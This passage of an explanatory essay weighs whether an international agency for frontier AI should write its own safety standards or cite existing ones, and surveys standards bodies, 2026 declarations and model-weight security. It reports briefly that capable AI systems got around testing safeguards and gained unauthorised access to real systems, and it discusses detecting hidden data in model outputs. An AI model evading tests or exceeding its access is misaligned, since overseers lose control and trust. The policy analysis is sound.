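# When an international AI agency should write its own safety standards and when it should refer to existing ones

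## Who writes safety standards, and what an international AI agency would add

A safety standard is a document that sets requirements, test methods or guidelines for repeated use, so that people who make or inspect the same kind of thing can do it the same way. Some standards only define terms, while others are very detailed. The American federal standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and requires laboratories to wash the test dummies' clothes at between 71 and 82 °C. This example comes from *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an overview by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI.

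Standards also exist for artificial intelligence, most of them voluntary. In 2026 a group of governments began asking whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need an international institution with the power to set safety standards. For each safety problem, such an agency would have to decide whether to write its own standard or give force to an existing one. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and workplaces have faced the same decision for decades.

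### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Unlike a law, which courts can enforce against everyone it covers, a standard is binding only when a law, a treaty or a contract makes it so. Governments can do this in several ways.

A government can give a safety standard legal force by writing the standard itself and enacting it. The US car-seat standard is part of US law, so there is almost no distinction between the standard and the regulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, often cites standards from the American National Standards Institute, a private body, and often amends its rules to cite the newer version when one comes out. The European Union's approach is less strict. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" to support product laws, and following them is enough to comply, but a manufacturer may instead show in some other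 way that its product meets the law.

A standard written as advice can become close to a rule within some years, even if no law mentions it. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a court may treat it as a measure of reasonable conduct in a lawsuit, and that governments may require their suppliers to follow it. A World Trade Organization agreement also forbids countries from departing from international standards to keep imports out.

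### Four kinds of author

Who votes on a standard and who pays to develop it vary a good deal with the kind of organization that writes it.

| Author | Who votes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental agency, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Member states | Member states, through their contributions |
| Standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | The body's members; in ISO, one national body per country | Members, through fees, and buyers of the finished documents |
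| Consortium | Member companies, under rules they set themselves | Member companies |
| National institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; the institute decides, under its government | Taxpayers |

A standards body is an organisation that writes standards by a formal consensus procedure. ISO, the largest general one, has more than 24,500 standards (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Each country may nominate one organisation, public or private, as a member of ISO. ISO has worked on AI since 2017 with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has a broader membership, writes AI standards that sometimes compete with those of ISO and the IEC. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is both a United Nations agency and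 a standards body.

Standards bodies can reach formal consensus without everybody taking part. Joining costs money, outsiders can rarely read the drafts, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds and refer to other standards that also cost money. The people who understand the technology well enough to draft standards usually work in industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks this arrangement works well for simple and fairly technical matters such as booster seats, where engineers understand the measurements and the remedies. It is less sure about AI, where deciding how thoroughly to test a system, and for which situations, partly involves judging whose harm counts.

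A consortium is a group of companies or other members that writes specifications under its own rules, usually faster than a standards body and with a narrower membership. The frontier developers are preparing something similar. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, which is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the planned body's name. If the Standards Authority follows FINRA closely, it would go further than an ordinary consortium, because FINRA can discipline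 the firms it oversees, while members of a typical consortium can choose whether to adopt its specifications.

A national institute is a government technical body that tests AI or writes guidance on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 after several rounds of public comment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists similar institutes in Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no single official institute at the time, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together do the same work.

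### Rules for the organisation and rules for the product

Standards also differ in what they regulate. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its processes. For example, a factory that follows ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, must adopt an environmental policy, set its own objectives and check its progress, but the standard does not limit how much the factory may discharge into a river. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for organisations that develop or use AI systems.

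A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve and a way to measure it. Car seats are again a good example: in a simulated crash, the dummy's head may travel forward only so far. An AI equivalent might allow a model to give usable help with making a nerve agent in at most one of a thousand attempts, by testers with a stated level of skill, a stated number of hours and stated access to the model. (The numbers here are invented.)

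The distinction matters because a company can run its processes exactly as a management-system standard prescribes and still release a dangerous model. A performance standard would catch the model if the test were sound, but that is far from assured for AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the score considerably. They quote the UK institute's 2024 view that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. NIST's framework reflects the same difficulty, listing the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing a particular test for any of them.

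People can sometimes put a number on a contested question. American employment practice, for example, has long used the "four-fifths rule", a crude rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate.

### The agency under discussion

On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland head the list. Others came from Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories said they made the call because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards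 and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

They demanded that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They wanted governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

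The leaders chose the cautious verb "explore" and named no date, budget or voting rule. They also gave standards work to both the institution and governments, since the governments that are to coordinate common standards would presumably continue doing so after the institution opened. The Call leaves open whether the institution would draft its own standards or endorse those of the governments.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. The companies with the strongest models are in the United States, and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from China.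 An agency with only the signatories as members could exercise some authority over those companies when they sold into its members' markets, but it would have none over the laboratories where they train the models.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a second group signed a longer text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée, the French presidency, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The second text therefore brought in Britain, France and Japan, but the US and Chinese governments and Google did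 not sign it.

Two passages in the Declaration bear on whether to write standards or refer to existing ones. In the first of their commitments, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks" and supported by common technical standards, which leans towards using what already exists. They later commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording lets national authorities decide whether to write a standard or accept somebody else's. The signatories mention the Call among the efforts that prepared the ground for the Declaration, but they do not repeat its proposal for a new institution.

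### Earlier designs

Proposals for an international AI agency are older than either text. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, had already counted 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to bodies that enforce restrictions. They also warned that states often prefer to extend an existing institution to cover a new problem, and that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations tend to underestimate this.

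The most detailed design from that year is the International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues. They borrowed from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organisation would then examine each state's regulation and certify the state, leaving individual companies to the national regulator. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. If certification also required states to enforce these bans, a state that wanted to trade with the others would have to help enforce the regime.

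In theory, this solves the problem of powerful countries not joining, because a country would lose access to members' markets for as long as it stayed out. But the strength of the threat depends on the size of those markets. If a coalition of middle-sized economies banned American AI, the ban might hurt the coalition more than the United States.

Trager and colleagues observed that the expertise needed to write standards for frontier AI sat largely in a small number of private organisations, and that any new body would need a structured way to draw on it, such as ICAO's technical panels. An agency would therefore start with no more technical knowledge than the organisations that already write standards, and probably with less. It would contribute authority across borders. ISO can publish a standard in every country but cannot compel anyone to follow it, while a national regulator can compel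 companies in its own territory but has little hold over the rest. An agency backed by a treaty could make one standard count in all its member states and check whether they apply it. It would need a good standard to do this, but could use one written by another body.

By 2025 researchers were separating these functions more clearly. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found three routes to international AI standards. Existing standards bodies could carry on, with technical help from the national institutes. The institutes could write the standards themselves, which Kristina Fort, whom they cite, expects to be quicker but to be seen as somewhat less legitimate. Or a new organisation, such as the one Trager and colleagues proposed, could develop the standards and monitor compliance. Scholefield and colleagues recommended a treaty that sets a threshold of computing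 power, above which a network of national institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause in development.

Proposals from 2026 differ most in whether an international body would establish, support or facilitate standards. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a US-led forum that "establishes accepted standards" and opens the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identified enforcement as the unresolved part. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, want an agency that supports common standards for testing and incident reporting and gives the existing network of national institutes a global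 home. They would begin with a coalition of willing states and would not have the agency license every model. In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism that "facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards". An agency that establishes standards may need a drafting staff, while one that supports or facilitates them could manage with a much smaller staff and spend its effort on judging standards that others have written.

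### Where matters stood in December 2026

No intergovernmental agency has a mandate to set safety standards for advanced AI. The closest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no power to set standards. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia, and places the organisation outside the UN system. If the organisation later takes up standards and the signatories of the Call create their own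 institution, there could be two agencies with only one or very few members in common. Kazakhstan has signed both the Call and the Shanghai agreement.

The most recent step, a small one, came on 12 November, when British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to explore closer work between their national institutes and to look for ways to cooperate on international standards. The statement creates no legal obligations and no agency.

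Whoever drafts a future agency's mandate will have to decide how the agency gets its standards. It could write them itself, with its own staff and procedure for adopting and revising them. It could give effect to a standard from ISO, a consortium or a national institute by citing it in the agency's rules. Or it could combine the two, for instance by setting the limit a model must meet and citing another body's test method.

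## The case for writing new standards and the case for using existing ones

Few people would object if an agency used an existing AI standard for settled matters such as vocabulary and record-keeping. The choice is harder for the newest hazards, because few standards cover them and many of the people who could write better ones work for the companies that would have to comply. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon made an early case for working through existing standards bodies, but he also warned that standards aimed at market efficiency and ethical concerns might not be enough to secure responsible deployment.

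### What fifty standards experts said

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, published in 2025 by Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi of Oxford University, draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts because there is very little public data on who drafts standards and none on who adopts them. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people who write standards at the traditional bodies, but also people from rival consortia and users of standards in government and business, because the first group has an interest in the answer. One interviewee joked that some standards-makers see ISO as the solution to every problem.

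The interviewees generally thought well of ISO, the IEC and the ITU. Governments and companies trust these bodies' procedures, many countries take part, and the bodies have produced influential standards. Forty-five countries participate in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, and another 25 observe.

The interviewees also described four weaknesses. Few companies adopt international AI standards, although some have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Committees have to settle disputes on technical grounds, which works better for measurements than for questions of value. Civil society groups, small companies and countries of the Global South take little part, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. ISO also takes 18 months to three years to produce a standard, which is slow compared with AI development. Attempts to include more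 people had made the delays worse, because newcomers reopened questions that committees had almost settled.

Roberts and Ziosi studied standards against bias in large language models, and caution that this case does not represent all of AI. Fairness depends heavily on local law and values. One interviewee pointed out that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent, so conflicting values are probably less of a problem for standards on that kind of hazard. Slow standard-setting is probably more of a problem there, because a delay could lead to deaths.

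Roberts and Ziosi doubt that newer organisations could replace the traditional standards bodies in AI safety, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for the internet when ISO's attempts at standards had little success. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, whereas an AI company can sell a model without any safety standard. The traditional bodies could also make more use of their fast-track procedures, but doing so would weaken the consensus that earns them trust, and they would still be slower than a consortium.

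The third way, which Roberts and Ziosi recommend, is a division of labour. ISO, the IEC and the ITU would handle well-established ("trailing-edge") problems, mostly through standards on management and process. Consortia and national institutes would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the latest models. In older industries, one document can be enough. A standard for shipping containers, for example, gives manufacturers all the dimensions and performance requirements they need. An AI standard might only require a developer to evaluate its model, and leave the benchmark to a group such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

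An agency that followed this advice could refer to one text for the process and another for the test, and would write its own only where one was missing. Someone would still have to make the two fit together. MLCommons has a formal liaison with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between the standards bodies and the national institutes appeared weak.

### Arguments for using existing standards

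The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries, favors using existing standards. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), it urges governments to cite published standards in their laws and purchasing rules instead of writing their own technical requirements.

The ICC's main reason is cost. A company that sells in ten countries with ten sets of requirements may have to test and document the same product ten times, which is hardest for small companies. The ICC doesn't estimate the total cost, which its own members would pay. The argument is also stronger against separate national rules than against an international agency's standard, which would replace ten sets of requirements with one, at least among the agency's members. For frontier models, most of the cost would fall on a few very large companies.

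The agency's own costs are a better reason for it to consider existing standards first. Standards bodies periodically decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw each standard they publish, and an agency that wrote its own standard would have to pay for that work for as long as the standard was in force. This maintenance is less valuable for AI than for car seats, though. ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), although a committee can start earlier.

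The ICC also wants to avoid duplication and conflict, but acknowledges that existing standards already overlap. ISO and the IEC write AI standards for every country, while the European standards bodies write others to support the EU's AI Act. Committees start new projects where a small amendment would do, and different bodies define risk, transparency and robustness differently. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. An agency that referred to one of them would at least tell companies which to follow. If it wrote another, it would have to be sure the improvement was worth the extra confusion.

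Trade law gives governments a further reason to prefer existing texts. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their regulations on international standards, so a country that applied the agency's text instead of ISO's might have to justify the choice. It would often have a reasonable defence, because the agreement makes broad exceptions where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the ISO standard covered only a company's processes, for example, a government could argue that it needed another text to limit what a model may do. Roberts and Ziosi note that countries do diverge from international standards in practice.

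Existing bodies also have people who know how to write standards. By August 2024 SC 42 had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more, and a new agency would need years to build comparable experience. But Fort points out that the committee's members are mostly general standards organisations, without the national institutes' deep knowledge of AI. Roberts and Ziosi heard in their interviews that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards bodies. That has changed for at least one company, as OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) lists SC 42 among the groups in which it participates. For frontier models, the argument from expertise therefore favours referring to the work of an institute or a consortium more than to ISO's.

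The remaining argument for using existing standards is that companies that already follow them would have less to change when they become binding. But few companies follow the international AI standards so far, and the interviewees saw regulation as one of the main ways to change that. An agency's requirement might increase uptake whether the agency wrote the standard itself or referred to an existing one, so uptake should seldom be the deciding factor.

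### Arguments for writing a new standard

Speed matters most in an emergency. If a new model turned out to help amateurs make biological weapons, an agency could not wait three years for an ISO committee to write a standard.

Governments can act faster than that without any standard. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both models, as SiliconANGLE reported. The newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, then knew what a company had to do to get permission to release a model. An order can stop a release, but companies need a standard to know how to satisfy the order. The agency could write one quickly, or cite a test that a national institute already uses, which might be quicker still. The need for speed is therefore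 a good reason to avoid ISO in an emergency, but a weaker reason for the agency to write every standard itself.

An agency that writes its own text can also decide how strict it should be. A standards body works by consensus, so its text tends to require only what most participants will accept. Even the ICC concedes that standards often arise from the needs of developers and deployers rather than those of regulators, which can leave them inconsistent with public policy.

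But governments also have to agree with one another, and their record on AI is no stricter. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) observes that the G7's work since 2023 has produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation. An agency might do better by citing another body's test method and writing only the pass mark, which would leave its members less to negotiate. Most of the technical work goes into the method, while the pass mark is largely a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, which governments are better placed to make than engineers.

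Independence from the regulated companies has become more pressing since the largest developers began to plan their own standards body. Demis Hassabis, whose proposal inspired the plan, expects industry to provide most of the money because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has his own interest in the dispute because his company competes with those laboratories. The large companies also disagree among themselves. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly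 advised President Trump against the idea.

An agency with its own drafters could still have this problem, because the drafters would need access to the models, computing power to test them, and conversations with the people who built them. They could get all of this from the companies and still be independent if member states paid their salaries and voted on the text. But if companies paid for most of the agency's work, the agency would face much the same objection as the industry body.

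Fort sees the price of ISO and IEC standards as a defect in anything meant as a public good. An agency could avoid this problem by writing its own standards and publishing them for free, but it would not have to. It could also refer to a text that is already free, such as NIST's risk management framework, or pay a standards body to make one free. OpenAI and others have also founded the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into openly available criteria for assessors.

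The last argument for writing new standards is that some hazards have no standards body working on them. ISO and the IEC rely on their members to demonstrate a market need by proposing a project and getting it approved. A hazard that worries security services more than customers may therefore find no sponsor. The relevant knowledge may also be secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) lists classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the things that the US government has and no private company can replicate.

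An agency could at least decide for itself that such a hazard needs a standard. It would not necessarily have the knowledge to write one, since governments are unlikely to share secrets with an organisation that has dozens of members. It might have to set the requirement and rely on national institutes to run the sensitive tests. Sometimes a standard is also missing because nobody knows enough to write it yet. Fort reports that NIST's list of standards topics separates those that are ready, such as shared testing practices and incident response plans, from those that need more basic research, such as techniques for interpreting what happens inside a model. An agency would be no better able than ISO to write standards on the topics that need more research.

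### Whether speed has to cost legitimacy

If faster procedures were always trusted less, an agency would have to give up some trust to gain speed. Fort's paper is useful here because it compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI, with the national institutes playing a different part in each. Fort rates each group for responsiveness (how fast it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy and expertise.

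| Who would write the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and shared testing methods |
| American and Chinese institutes, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and standards that let systems work together |

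These Seoul signatories are ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, together with the European Union. Fort expects them to move quickly because they are few and fairly like-minded. She also expects other countries, especially China, to resist standards they had no part in writing.

In the table, each step up in legitimacy comes with a step down in responsiveness. But the ratings are Fort's own judgements, and three cases are too few to establish a rule. The first group's "low" rating for legitimacy also looks harsh, since Fort writes in her discussion that its narrow membership might "slightly" decrease its legitimacy and that the institutes' reputation might raise it among allied countries.

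The high rating for SC 42 depends largely on the number of countries with a vote, but having a vote does not ensure influence. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described larger and more active delegations from the Global North, while members from the Global South often abstained. Fort also counts protection from industry capture as part of legitimacy, and she thinks the institutes could improve SC 42 in this respect because they represent the public interest and have their own technical knowledge. A small group of publicly funded institutes might therefore be both faster than SC 42 and less dependent on companies, though fewer countries would have a say.

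Broad participation can still slow a committee when new participants reopen old questions. But this happens during drafting, so an agency could have a small group of institutes write the text and a larger membership vote on it. Fort similarly suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42, which would turn them into international standards. She presents the three models as tracks that can run in parallel.

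If approval happens in two stages, the larger body may reject the text or change it after companies have spent money complying with the first version. Its members may also resent being asked to approve a standard that a few rich countries have already put into force. Two-stage approval therefore reduces the trade-off shown in the table but does not remove it.

Politics has also changed since Fort wrote. Her first model, which she considers suitable for safety thresholds, assumes that the United States would work closely with its allies, but the US government signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. Her second model needs cooperation with China, which, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance. SC 42 is the only one of the three that already has members from all sides, but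 it is also the slowest.

### The companies' offer and two answers to it

The companies have made their own proposals. At a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set global standards for advanced models (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). The meeting produced no binding commitments.

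Two weeks later Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept the offer on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part alongside the companies, with governments overseeing the process, and the result must be enforceable. Brookings, a Washington research institute that discloses Google and Meta among its donors, also wants the standards to go beyond technical matters and include rules of market behaviour, such as giving independent developers access to computing power. Existing AI standards offer little on how a dominant company should treat its competitors, so an agency that accepted this advice would probably have to write many of those rules itself, and might have less time for safety.

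OpenAI set out its plan in more detail on 21 September, the day the Call appeared. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system led by the United States and built on the national institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, consulting independent experts and developers of open and closed models. The standards would cover how to measure the automation of AI research inside a company, when such research needs immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

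These subjects are well chosen, because an outside body would struggle to write standards on them without the companies' help. The proposal is also legally modest. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. But in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published twelve days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for something more prescriptive than a standards forum, closer to the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

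OpenAI and Brookings both use finance as a model. OpenAI likes that countries share technical standards on financial stability without giving up national authority, while Brookings emphasises the consequences of ignoring them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and countries that fail to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force risk being blacklisted in financial markets. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agency could let national institutes draft a standard, as OpenAI proposes, and its members could still agree in advance to make it binding under their own laws.

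They would also have to decide how to involve China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May Lehane suggested a global body that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and potentially include China. OpenAI did not name a Chinese institute among those it listed in September. If Chinese developers did not help write the standards and their government did not adopt them, open-weight models from China could spread without meeting the standards, even in countries that enforced them on all other developers.

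## Stating the safety need and finding the standards that address it

An agency cannot judge whether an existing standard is good enough until it has written down what the standard has to achieve. A goal such as "frontier AI must be secure" is of little use because hundreds of documents deal with secure AI in some sense. To help officials search for standards, the statement needs five parts: the hazard, the system and the stage of its life that the rule covers, the required result, the evidence that would show the result has been achieved, and the date by which the rule must apply.

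### A worked example: the theft of a frontier model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

To describe this hazard, the agency has to specify the kind of attacker, since measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels in 2024, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 should hold against crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 against most standard operations by leading state-grade attackers, and level 5 against most of their top-priority operations.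 Suppose the agency chooses level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The agency also has to say which models the rule covers and at what stages. A standard for products on sale would not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to become more valuable than the ones companies sell, as AI takes over more AI research. The rule should therefore apply from training until every copy is deleted, including backups and copies held by cloud providers.

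The required result is harder to state. Everyone wants "no theft", but no inspector can confirm that in advance, and a successful theft may stay secret for years. The agency could instead limit something that inspectors can measure, such as the time an attacker would need to smuggle a whole copy out over the network. If the weights take up *W* bytes and an attacker can send out *b* bytes per second unnoticed, the theft takes *W*/*b* seconds. For weights of two terabytes and a leak of one megabyte per second, that is about 23 days. If the agency wanted the theft to take at least five years, it would have to hold the leak to about 13 kilobytes per second. (The sizes and times here are invented.)

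A popular model sends out far more than 13 kilobytes of ordinary text every second, so the limit can only apply to data that nobody has checked. This is why *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's output for hidden data, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The calculation also doesn't cover someone carrying a disk out of the building, so the agency would need a second requirement, for example that nobody may be alone with the hardware.

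Good evidence of either result would be an independent inspection of the site, a measurement of the outgoing connections, and a report from a hired team that tried to steal a dummy file of the same size. A certificate that the company has a security policy would not be evidence of either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that developers write for themselves, illustrates what happens when the required result isn't stated. Anthropic promised to check that its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The review gave Anthropic only 10% for its quantitative security thresholds, because the company had given a vague estimate of the resources to devote to security and no number that its measures must meet.

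What the agency can ask for depends on the date by which it needs protection. Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take longest, such as special buildings and hardware, because a company cannot add them at short notice. They want level 5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and they want companies that have prepared for it to be able to switch it on within six months. If the agency needed protection by the middle of 2027, it would probably have to accept a lower level or restrict the training of the models concerned.

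The full statement of the need might read: "From 1 January 2029, the developer of any model that can do most AI research unaided must keep the model's weights where a level 5 attacker would need at least five years to copy them out unnoticed, and where nobody can access the hardware alone. This applies from the start of training until the weights are deleted. Independent inspectors must confirm compliance every year by taking measurements and trying to steal the weights."

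This version gives officials something to search for. It also shows that the security standard depends on a capability test, because the rule applies only to models that can do most AI research unaided. If the standards for testing capabilities didn't cover this, the security standard would be incomplete too.

### Where to look

An agency could sensibly start its search with the AI Standards Exchange Database, which the ITU, ISO and the IEC launched in July 2025 with the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the AI Standards Hub as partners. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), the database gave access to more than 700 standards and technical reports at launch, some in force and some under development. Users can search by keyword and filter by industry and use. In a demonstration at the launch, a search for IEEE standards on AI in health returned three.

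The standards bodies supply the entries, so the database covers their own work best. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* likewise uses the word "standard" only for consensus documents from standards bodies. That definition excludes NIST's guidelines, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues and the developers' own safety policies, but an agency could cite any of them if the text were good enough. Its officials would therefore also need to search the websites of national institutes and consortia, and ask committee members about drafts that outsiders cannot read.

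Officials can check each search result against the five parts of the need in turn. They will be able to rule out many documents immediately because these concern another hazard or another stage of a model's life cycle. They then have to read the rest to see whether they contain a limit and a way to test it.

### How a search can mislead

Some standards cover less than their titles suggest. ITU-T F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models – Benchmark* (2025), has no heading for dangerous capabilities in its table of contents, though an official looking for a way to test them might expect one from the title. (A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.) The table of contents lists requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. In its summary, the ITU recommends the standard to companies that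 want to improve their models and to users who want to choose one. The agency would learn little about safety from a high score, because a model that did very well on reasoning and knowledge might even be more dangerous.

Searching for "safety" can also turn up irrelevant standards. For example, the ITU's AI standard F.748.41 (ITU, 2025) covers systems that detect how people drive. It may well make roads safer, but it has nothing to do with frontier models.

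People also mistake drafts for standards. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is easy to mistake for one because it has a number (AI 800-1), an official cover and a subject that matches the agency's interests. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes it as a second public draft, open for comment until March 2025, and NIST was still calling it a draft in October 2026. A search can easily turn up several such documents, and an agency that counted them as finished would think it had far more standards to refer to than it does.

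Different vocabularies cause the third problem. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both sets of terms on several departments' websites. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old terms. NIST has renamed its current projects but not changed its earlier documents, so anyone searching its publications needs both terms. "SI" is also NIST's code for "system and information integrity", a group of ordinary computer-security measures. CAISI has also changed its initials, to CAISSI.

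Even people who agree on the term may define it differently. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from early 2026, gives four definitions of AI. The one from ISO and the IEC covers systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", while the OECD's allows for "explicit or implicit objectives". If an AI system developed aims that nobody had given it, a company might argue that a standard that uses the ISO definition did not apply. Weights also have several names. Thiergart and colleagues count them among a laboratory's "critical assets", and NIST writes of "model artifacts".

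### Organisational risk management

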